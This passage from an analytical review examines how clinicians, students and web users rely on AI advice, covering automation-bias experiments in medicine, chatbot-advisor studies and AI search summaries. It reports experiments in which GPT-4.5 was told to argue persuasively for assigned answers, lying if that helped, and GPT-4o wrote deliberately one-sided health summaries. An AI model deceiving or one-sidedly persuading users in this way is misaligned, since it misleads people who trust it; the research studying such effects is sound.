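Chanda and colleagues report that accuracy improved at every level of experience. They do not break down the two reliance rates by experience, and the sample is too small to do so. The 46 physicians made only 48 decisions in which they were right and CORA was wrong. If the 20 physicians with at least ten years' experience made a proportional share of these, the comparison would be between roughly 21 of their decisions and 27 by less experienced physicians. The standard error of the difference in self-reliance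 would then be about 14 percentage points, and the true gap would have to be around 39 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. No non-dermatologists took part, so the study also cannot show the effect of dermatological training.

Experiments with medical images give better evidence on that. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written them and others that an experienced radiologist had.

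| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Accepted one | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The radiologists thus accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%, a modest difference given the radiologists' years of specialist training. Participants saw the advice together with the X-ray, without first giving their own diagnosis, so some of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake without the advice. The radiologists also rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

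In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
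|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on right suggestions would see little difference by experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones but still got most images wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong on 12 of 40 images, which might have made readers more cautious, so each error could be more likely to mislead them if the system rarely made one.

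### Being right first and holding on

A physician who ends up right despite wrong advice has usually reached the right answer alone and then kept it. Expertise could help with either step, and recent experiments differ on which one it helps.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed eardrums from 21 photographs, first on their own and then with suggestions from an invented AI that was wrong on three. AI reliance was 51.2% (784 of 1,530) and self-reliance was 46.0% (148 of 322), both lower than the dermatologists'. Some of the switching was mere inconsistency, because participants also changed 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them.

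On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell in every group:

| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong advice | Net loss as a share of first accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 36% |

The most experienced physicians were the most accurate when the advice was wrong, mainly because they had been right more often before seeing it. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about the same proportion whatever their experience. The most experienced group had only 34 people, so these figures are rough.

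*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found the opposite pattern, in which experience did not improve readers' first judgements but helped them keep those judgements after an AI false alarm. Nine readers examined scans of brain arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery wall. Of the scans where the AI would later raise a false alarm, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers each initially rated 60–63% as unremarkable. When they saw the false alarms, the figure fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and 47% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

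Radiology trainees showed a similar gap. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 of them written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For those in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The senior trainees also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 out of 5, against 3 for the juniors.

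The patterns may differ because experts could spot the errors in the advice more easily in some experiments than in others. The false aneurysms included harmless variations in the shape of arteries, which an experienced reader has probably seen before. The wrong cancer estimates were typically 41 percentage points away from the sound ones and contradicted the written findings. A photograph of an eardrum, seen for 30 seconds, may offer no such clue. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but it fits the dermatologists' results. They kept 92% of their right answers when they saw no support for CORA's answer and 35% when they saw some.

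### What expertise protects against

Experts who follow wrong advice less often may be following all advice less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. People with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower on a 0-to-1 scale of reliance on the AI than people with under five. The scale counts reliance on both good and bad advice, so a lower score is not necessarily better.

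The rate at which wrong AI advice overturns right judgements depends heavily on the denominator. In the same experiment, wrong advice overturned a right judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, which is close to the rates of 6–11% in earlier medical studies. The equivalent figure for the dermatologists is 17 of 736, or 2.3%. But they had only 48 right answers that wrong advice could overturn, and it overturned 17 of them, or 35%.

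The evidence is mixed on whether experts make good use of correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a disorder of the gullet, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after correct advice. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with. But in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of detecting air around the lung, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with the AI's help, which suggests that experts can benefit greatly on cases they find hard.

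In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested marks showing where the problem was on an X-ray, which serve much the same purpose as a citation. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among physicians who were not radiologists and by 3.4% among radiologists. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too close to show that the groups differ. All the advice was correct, so the experiment did not test whether marks in the wrong place would have misled the radiologists too.

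Expertise therefore protects physicians best against errors that a trained person can recognise. It also means that they are right more often before they see the advice, so they need it less often. It protects them much less when they are unsure and the wrong answer looks well supported, which is also when they are most likely to consult an AI.

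## Students advised by a chatbot that was always right or always wrong

The dermatologists never learned whether the AI's answers were right. People who look things up with a chatbot often don't either, or they learn too late to adjust. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how much such feedback matters, using advisors that ranged from always right to always wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each of their answers before getting advice, so the experiments also show how well confidence protects people from a bad advisor.

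### Thirty questions and five conversations

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. The researchers gave them 30 two-choice questions, chosen because people often get them wrong, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a dropped bullet lands before one fired horizontally from the same height at the same moment (it doesn't). In the first experiment, students averaged 49%, about what guessing would produce.

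Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes per question. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, lying if that helped. The researchers warned students that the advisor might not always be correct.

The chatbot established its record in the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time with one group of students, half the time with another and never with a third. The researchers chose questions each student had felt especially sure about, two that the student had answered correctly and two incorrectly. In all three groups, the chatbot agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice.

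The fifth conversation measured the effect of that record. The researchers randomly decided whether to use a question the student had got right or wrong, then picked the question of that kind the student was least sure about. The advisor always argued for the other answer, and the researchers counted the student as persuaded if they switched to it.

Some students would have switched without any advice, because their first answer was a guess. Jones and colleagues estimated how many with a formula:

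chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

The chance that a student switches answers by guessing is (1 − c) / 2, where c is the student's confidence from 0 to 1. This assumes that a student repeats the first answer with probability c and otherwise guesses, and that half of all guesses land on the other answer. For example, a student who is 20% confident that the dropped bullet lands first has a (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 chance of switching. Average confidence on the final question was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%.

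The formula assumes that a student who is guessing marks 0%. Some may have marked 50% instead, to mean an even chance of being right. For them, the formula gives 25% when the true figure is 50%. The researchers had no group that answered twice without an advisor, so they could not check the baseline directly.

### With and without feedback

In Experiment 1, with 123 students, the screen showed the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, with 128, it did not.

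| Advisor's record | Persuaded on the final question, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who got feedback trusted the always-wrong advisor less than the always-right one. After the last conversation, they rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1. Yet on the final question, 61% of the students with the always-wrong advisor had switched to its answer, though anyone who had noticed it was always wrong would have kept their own. This group had only 37 students, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 77%. The 61% was significantly above the 40% baseline, but the range includes the 50% that pure guessing would produce.

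Without feedback, the advisor's record made no visible difference. But the two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison in Experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, they now chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) as the final question, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. By the formula, only about 3% of students should have switched by chance. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

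| Advisor's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48% of students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of on the advice of a model that had been wrong every time, compared with 38% for a model that had been right every time. This 10-point difference is probably due to chance, since the two groups had 97 students in total and the standard error is about 10 points. For the same reason, the experiment cannot rule out that a good record raises the percentage by a few points even without feedback.

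Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high, and that seeing errors lowers it more than seeing successes raises it. The first column of the table complicates this conclusion. Among students advised by the always-right model, 67% of those who got feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who did not, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Confirmed successes seem to have increased trust here. Feedback also showed students that two of the four answers they had felt sure about were wrong, so they may have deferred to the model partly because they had become less confident in themselves.

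### Hints and human advisors

In Experiment 3, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. This fits Yaniv's explanation that people discount advice when they can't see the reasons for it. But feedback on the advisor's record affected both conversations and hints in much the same way, so students could learn from that record which advisor to believe, without needing a conversation.

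In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online got advice from either a newer model, GPT-5, or another participant. Everyone got feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. On the final question, a model that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

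This comparison is between a well-informed advisor, GPT-5, and ordinary people. The human advisors had no special knowledge of the questions, which they had answered themselves before being assigned a side to defend. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when the assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for GPT-5. Someone who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right has little reason to trust the advisor more. A human advisor who knew the subject, such as a physics teacher, might have gained as much trust from a good record as GPT-5 did.

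### Being sure and being right

In all four experiments, people were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer. In Experiment 1, this pattern appeared within a single group of students. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded 35% of those it disagreed with on the fourth question, which students felt sure about. It persuaded 61% on the fifth, which they felt unsure about, even though they had seen it give another wrong answer by then.

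Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge on these questions. When people were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly less often than for answers overall. The researchers chose the questions partly because they were misleading, so confidence is probably a better guide on most subjects.

The design makes it possible to compare people who were sure and right with people who were sure and wrong. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person and its record did not determine whether its claim was true. From these they estimated how often the model would succeed:

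| Person's first answer | Persuaded if 50% confident | Persuaded if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right (the model argues for the wrong answer) | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong (the model argues for the right answer) | 83% | 77% |

True and false claims were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident. Among people who were 90% confident, true claims were more persuasive by about 17 points, mostly because those who were confident and right resisted false claims. People who were confident but wrong showed little resistance, which was good because the model was correcting their mistake.

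Knowledge may explain the difference, because someone who understands why both bullets land together can find the flaw in an argument that they don't. But the model may also have argued badly for false answers, which it had to do whenever the person was right, since each question had only two possible answers. It gave up its assigned position in 8% of conversations when that position was false and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily and fills its jar on day 10. When the model had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5 (it was day 9), it gave up 54% of the time. Leaving out conversations in which the model gave up weakened the overall advantage of true claims but not how much that advantage depended on confidence.

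In Experiment 3, without feedback, true hints persuaded 25% of the students they contradicted and false hints persuaded 32%, so students who were right were no better at resisting an assertion made without an argument. People seem to need an argument to evaluate before their knowledge helps them, just as the dermatologists needed a citation that visibly failed to support the answer.

Participants who rated themselves more experienced in physics, logic or probability gave slightly more accurate and more confident answers, but they were not more resistant to persuasion in any of the three subjects. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts. The researchers also chose each person's questions based on that person's confidence, so self-rated experts and novices mostly discussed questions on which they felt similarly sure. If expertise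 works by making people surer of correct answers, this design would hide much of its effect. A liking for effortful thinking weakly predicted resistance.

### Familiarity with a single question

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants about their knowledge of each problem separately. The 125 participants had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it given time, or could not solve it. They then saw the AI's answer, which most groups received with some kind of explanation, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right.

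The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, someone who accepted them at random would average 50%.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
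| An argument for the answer | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against it | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

False trust rises from left to right in every row. Each row covers only 25 people and about 200 judgements, split three ways, so the differences between explanations are mostly too uncertain to interpret. The pattern holds in all five separate groups, which is better evidence that familiarity helps. But even when people said they knew the answer, between a fifth and a third of the AI answers they accepted were wrong.

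Partial knowledge barely helped people who saw only the AI's answer. Those who thought they might solve the problem judged 47.4% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who could not solve it. When people saw arguments on both sides, the figures were 64.0% and 56.7%. This pattern resembles the difference between conversations and hints, though the numbers are small.

Familiarity may not fully explain the results in the left-hand column. Only people who said they knew the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's, and committing to an answer may itself make people more careful. The problems people recognised were probably also easier, which makes errors easier to see.

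### When the chatbot states its own confidence

People who can't judge an answer themselves might look for signs of how reliable it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested two such signs, the chatbot's stated confidence and its sources, with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right. The wrong ones recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, in words or as a percentage (85% or 30%), and some showed sources.

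Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Both effects are small, but the indicator affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Sources had little effect on trust, and neither sources nor confidence indicators clearly raised trust above its level with no indicator.

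The experiment did not measure what participants knew about plants, physics or drugs, so the averages may hide a minority who spotted the error. If one person in ten recognised a wrong answer and rated it 1.5 points lower, that alone would produce the 0.15-point gap. Many people probably overestimate their ability to spot such errors. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

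The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The type of indicator no longer affected trust. Trust fell somewhat further when the chatbot had presented its wrong answer with high confidence.

Feedback thus had far more effect than any label, as in the experiments with students. But participants rated their trust immediately after getting the feedback, and they never had to decide whether to use the chatbot's next answer. Ratings and decisions can differ widely. Students rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet most of them had just followed its advice.

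### Catching an error and turning the page

If the nurse from the flu vaccination example catches a chatbot in a mistake about vaccines, will she trust it less when she asks it that evening about mortgages, which she knows nothing about?

Crichton (2002), a novelist, suggested in a speech that people still trust a source after noticing its errors on a subject they know. His example was a newspaper reader who finds an article on a familiar subject full of errors, then turns the page and believes the next article. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and he admitted that he was using a famous name to make the idea sound more important. He offered it as an observation and did not test it in an experiment.

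Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues comes close to testing it. On the early questions, where students felt sure, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 53% of the students it disagreed with, and the always-right one persuaded 83%. Many students therefore resisted false arguments without any feedback. At the end, students also estimated that the always-wrong advisor had made more errors than the always-right one. Yet on the last question, where they felt unsure, the two advisors were equally persuasive.

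Forgetting is only one possible explanation. Each advisor had disagreed with the student twice and agreed twice, and the student had felt equally sure each time, so students couldn't tell from the pattern of agreement which advisor was the bad one. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. The nurse is in a stronger position because she can know that the chatbot is wrong. The questions were also all similar, so the experiment tests whether distrust carries over from one puzzle to another, not from medicine to finance.

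Other research suggests the opposite. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes an earlier finding, called the "one bad apple" effect, that people who saw one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites evidence that people generalise from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. If distrust spreads between different systems, one would expect it to spread between subjects within a single system. But the failures in that research were apparently obvious, whereas Crichton's reader has to recognise them unaided.

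Whether distrust should spread is a separate question. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus discusses how people often test a source on what they already know and, if it passes, believe it on the rest. This works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source were reliable only on what the reader already knew. Magnus argues that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little evidence of its reliability on the next. In 2023, ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, fairly well and then give a flatly wrong account of a closely related thesis.

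If that is right, how good a chatbot's answer about vaccines is should have little effect on how much the nurse trusts it about mortgages. Ignoring an error about vaccines would then be less foolish than Crichton's name for it implies. I don't think this applies to every error, though. A wrong figure may be specific to vaccines, but a chatbot that invents a source instead of saying it doesn't know could easily do the same with mortgages.

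No published experiment seems to have tested Crichton's observation directly. A test would need experts in one field and a chatbot that gives some of them wrong answers in that field, without anyone pointing out the errors. The researchers would then compare how often the two groups follow its advice in a field that neither group knows.

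## Search pages with an AI summary, read by people who know the issue well or poorly

Many people come across AI text passively, when a search engine such as Google puts an AI-written summary above its results. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 American adults, only 17% said they rarely or never saw such summaries, and 13% were not sure how often they did. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real search queries in seven countries and got an AI summary for 51% of the health queries that weren't about Covid.

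In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether these summaries change opinions on debated health issues, and whether the effect is smaller among people who know the issue well.

### The same search results with and without a summary

In April 2025, 2,004 American adults each looked at a mock page of search results on raw (unpasteurised) milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary written by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to stress only the benefits or only the harms. Half of the summaries appeared at the top of the page and half in the middle. The control group of 396 saw no summary.

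GPT-4o based its summaries only on the 12 search results, so the control group had access to the same information. For example, the summary of raw milk's benefits mentioned protection against childhood allergies and left out bacteria that can cause kidney failure, but results on the same page covered both. Since the summaries added no facts, any effect they had came from what they emphasised and repeated, or from people's trust in AI.

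Afterwards, participants rated the issue on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one attitude score. Participants also rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they were to consume the product and how much they supported a related policy.

| Compared with no summary | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
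| Intention to consume | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 | −0.34 |

(The policy questions were about restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk. Since harm summaries lowered the score, the researchers presumably reversed the scale.)

Both kinds of summary changed attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but only the harm summaries had a statistically significant effect on intentions and policy. This doesn't show that harm summaries work better, because the effects of the two kinds did not differ significantly in strength for any outcome. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but their test combined the two kinds, so the harm summaries could produce a significant result almost alone.

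The summary's position on the page mattered less. Harm summaries lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. Benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.15 points more at the top, but that difference could be chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

About a fifth of participants were wrong about whether their page had a summary, but excluding them did not change the main results. Participants also couldn't click on any result. This made the page less realistic, but perhaps not by much, because people click less when there is a summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment with 1,065 Chrome users. Showing Google's summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, according to the trade site PPC Land. Real searchers may therefore see less of the other side than these participants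 did, and a one-sided summary could influence them more.

### How the effect changes with familiarity

Participants rated their familiarity with the issue's health effects from 1 to 6. For each extra point, the effect of a benefit summary on attitudes was 0.19 points smaller (p = .003). The average effect was 0.38. If the effect changes at a constant rate, as the regression assumes, it would be about half the average for someone one point more familiar than average, almost zero for someone two points more familiar, and about twice the average for someone two points less familiar.

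Harm summaries showed no such pattern for attitudes (p = .63). The next table gives the interactions for familiarity and general trust in AI, which participants also rated from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues report only p-values for some of the weaker interactions.

| Change in effect per extra point | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: attitude | −0.19 (p = .003) | p = .630 |
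| Familiarity: intention | −0.20 (p = .003) | −0.11 (p = .103) |
| Familiarity: policy | −0.09 (p = .146) | p = .459 |
| Trust in AI: attitude | +0.25 (p = .001) | p = .314 |
| Trust in AI: intention | +0.22 (p = .007) | −0.16 (p = .045) |
| Trust in AI: policy | +0.12 (p = .098) | −0.17 (p = .023) |

Benefit summaries raise the ratings, so a minus sign means that they persuade less as familiarity or trust increases. Harm summaries lower the ratings, so a minus sign means that they persuade more. People who trusted AI more were therefore more persuaded by both kinds of summary. Trust in AI is separate from familiarity with the issue.

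The researchers used Johnson-Neyman plots to show where an effect is statistically significant. The horizontal axis shows the moderator, here familiarity from 1 to 6. A straight line shows the summary's estimated effect at each level, b1 + b3·K in the earlier notation. The uncertainty band around the line is narrow near the average familiarity and wider towards the ends. The effect is significant wherever the whole band lies above or below zero, and the threshold is the point where the edge of the band touches zero. When the moderator was trust in AI, for example, benefit summaries had a significant effect on attitudes among people who rated their trust above 3.43.

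The effect at 3.4 is almost the same as at 3.5, so a threshold does not mark the point where persuasion begins. A plot can also have a threshold when there is no good evidence that the moderator matters, just because the confidence band widens towards one end. Xu and colleagues report thresholds for several interactions that they call marginally significant, with p-values as high as .12. For one of these, they report that putting a benefit summary at the top of the page helped only among people with familiarity below 3.39.

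### A probable slip about harm summaries

Xu and colleagues seem to name the wrong kind of summary in one sentence. In their passage on harm summaries, they write that *benefit* summaries were more persuasive about intentions among people whose familiarity was above 2.85. This contradicts their finding that benefit summaries affected intentions more among less familiar people. The sentence also refers to the second row of their plots, but the comparison of benefit summaries with no summary is in the first.

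The word should almost certainly be "harm", a reading the coefficients also support. Harm summaries lowered intentions by 0.35 on average, and the interaction of −0.11 makes that drop larger as familiarity rises. One would expect these two coefficients to produce a significant effect above 2.85 but not below it.

According to the corrected sentence, summaries of harms put people off more if they knew the issue well. The evidence for this is weak (p = .103), but it does not support the idea that familiarity generally protects people from one-sided summaries.

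### Is the difference between benefits and harms real?

In the experiment, the interaction between summaries and attitudes was significant for benefit summaries but not for harm summaries. As Data Colada warns, that is not enough to conclude that the two interactions differ. The reported figures allow a rough test of the difference, assuming that familiarity and attitudes varied about equally in all groups.

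On average, people who read a benefit summary ended up 0.77 points more favourable than people who read a harm summary. This gap shrinks by roughly 0.16 to 0.22 points for each extra point of familiarity, which is at least three times the standard error. The summaries therefore seem to influence attitudes less among people more familiar with the issue. But finding out which summaries lose influence requires comparing each group with the control group, which was only half as large as either of them. The p-value for a difference between benefit and harm summaries in how much influence they lose is between .06 and .17, depending on the direction of the small harm interaction, so the difference could be chance.

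Chance is a less convincing explanation for the benefit result itself. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance but treated the moderators as exploratory. They ran 24 moderator tests (familiarity and trust, two kinds of summary, three outcomes, presence and position). If none of the 24 effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as .003 would be about 7%. Familiarity produced two p-values that low, one for attitudes and one for intentions, but these outcomes overlap so much that the second adds little evidence.

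Xu and colleagues suggest that novelty explains the asymmetry, if it is real, but this doesn't seem to fit the results for harm summaries. Earlier research found that arguments persuade people more when they seem new, and the benefits may have been news mainly to people who did not know the issue. For harm summaries to work equally well on everyone, the harms would have to be either equally new to both groups or already well known to both. They were probably well known, because the alleged dangers in these public controversies get a lot of attention. Harm summaries should then have had a weak effect on both groups, but they changed attitudes as much as benefit summaries did.

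Another possible explanation is that warnings influence even people who have heard them before. Someone who knows that raw milk can carry *E. coli* may still be put off by a reminder, whereas someone who knows its supposed benefits gains little from hearing them again. This fits research on loss framing, which finds that messages about harm are often more effective when the behaviour seems risky. The explanation would be more convincing if harm summaries had clearly had a stronger effect overall.

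The best explanation may be that people who know an issue well already view it more favourably, as regular users of artificial sweeteners probably do. Their attitude scores would have less room to rise and more room to fall, so summaries of benefits would seem to affect them less, but summaries of harms would not. The experiment measured attitudes only once, after people had read the page, so it cannot separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of prior attitudes. The control group could provide a partial check, since its members' attitudes at each level of familiarity show roughly what the other participants' attitudes were before reading.

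Averaging across issues causes a similar problem. If sweeteners were the most familiar issue and also had the least persuasive benefit summary, the averages would show this pattern even if familiarity made no difference within any single issue.

Averaging over issues may also hide readers' good judgement. Some of the pages contained false information, which the researchers corrected afterwards. A person who knows the science should discount both a summary that praises raw milk and one that warns that modified genes in food might alter human DNA. Because the first summary is about benefits and the second is about harms, comparing average results for benefit and harm summaries cannot show whether knowledge helped people resist the weaker argument on each issue.

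### What a familiarity rating measures

One person can become familiar with raw milk by studying microbiology, and another by reading websites that sell it. Both might rate their familiarity 5 out of 6, but they would react quite differently to the same summary. The rating measures how much contact people think they have had with the subject. Like other self-ratings, it is probably only a weak guide to what they know.

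The participants also gave the rating after seeing the page. Xu and colleagues chose this order so that the question would not make people focus on the topic beforehand, but reading the page may have changed their answers. Suppose a benefit summary impresses one reader with arguments she has never heard, and she concludes that she knew little about the issue. Another reader ignores the summary and still thinks he knows plenty. Unfamiliar people would then appear easier to persuade, even though they felt unfamiliar because the summary had persuaded them.

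Education is an even less direct measure of topic knowledge, and it can have the opposite relation to trust. In their main experiment, Li and Aral gave 4,927 American adults identical answers on nine subjects, including gun control and inflation, presented as either AI search or ordinary search. People with a college degree trusted the AI version more than people without one did. But a degree doesn't necessarily cover these subjects, and graduates may be more used to AI. Adding reference links to the AI's answers raised trust whether or not the links were valid, and raised it more among people without a degree. Less educated readers may thus have been more influenced by links that didn't show whether an answer was accurate.

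### General and specialised topics

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of order by asking about familiarity before people read the texts. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) did this in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, a laboratory study with 30 university students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering. Each student considered eight topics, four that required some knowledge of chemistry, such as PFAS ("forever chemicals"), and four that did not, such as a ban on TikTok. The students read a short description of each topic, took a side and rated their familiarity from 1 to 5. They then read five short texts, some by an AI and some by people, and said whether they had changed their mind. Finally, they saw a label naming each text's source, which was false for half of the topics, and could change their mind again.

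Across the 240 decisions, students were less likely to change sides on topics they rated as more familiar (log-odds coefficient −0.489, p = .013). Each extra point of familiarity multiplied the odds of a change by about 0.61. A student with a 30% chance of changing sides would have had about a 21% chance if they had rated the topic one point more familiar.

This only loosely supports the benefit found in the search experiment. The students read AI and human texts together, so the coefficient describes openness to new information of any kind. The researchers also reached their statistical model by dropping predictors from a larger one, which tends to make the remaining results look more certain than they are. The model includes ratings that students gave after reading, such as how helpful they found the texts, and these ratings may depend on whether a text changed their mind.

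Li and colleagues also conclude that students changed their minds less on the specialised topics, and that those without the training kept their first opinion because they could not follow the arguments. But whether a topic required chemistry is not among the significant predictors in their model. Their explanation also implies that people change their minds less when they don't understand a topic, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that they change them less when they are familiar with it. Both could be true, for example if people who don't understand a subject ignore the arguments and people who know it well reject them, but 30 students are too few to show such a pattern.

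Of the 22 students whose interviews the researchers analysed, 19 were less likely to change their opinion if they had heard of the issue before *and* already had an attitude towards it. People have had time to take sides on familiar topics, so some of the resistance that studies attribute to familiarity may come from prior attitude.

Researchers can also compare a familiar issue with a less familiar one instead of comparing people. Shehata, Glogger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Same News Frames, Different Issues*, using 1,956 people in Sweden and news texts unrelated to AI. Texts stressing economic consequences influenced beliefs about both climate change, the familiar issue, and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, the less familiar one. Evidently, the way a text presents an issue can influence people even when the issue is well known.

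### Claims that people had met before

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked about familiarity with a particular claim, which is narrower than familiarity with an issue. Their 208 participants checked eight claims taken mostly from real fact-checks, such as that a wind turbine never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and most participants also saw an explanation. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research, and marked what they had based that decision on. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

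At the end, participants said how much they had known about each claim beforehand. They used their own knowledge more often when they had some, but this barely changed how often they accepted the AI's verdict:

| Shown with the verdict | Accepted it, some prior knowledge | Accepted it, no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 55.3% | 59.2% |
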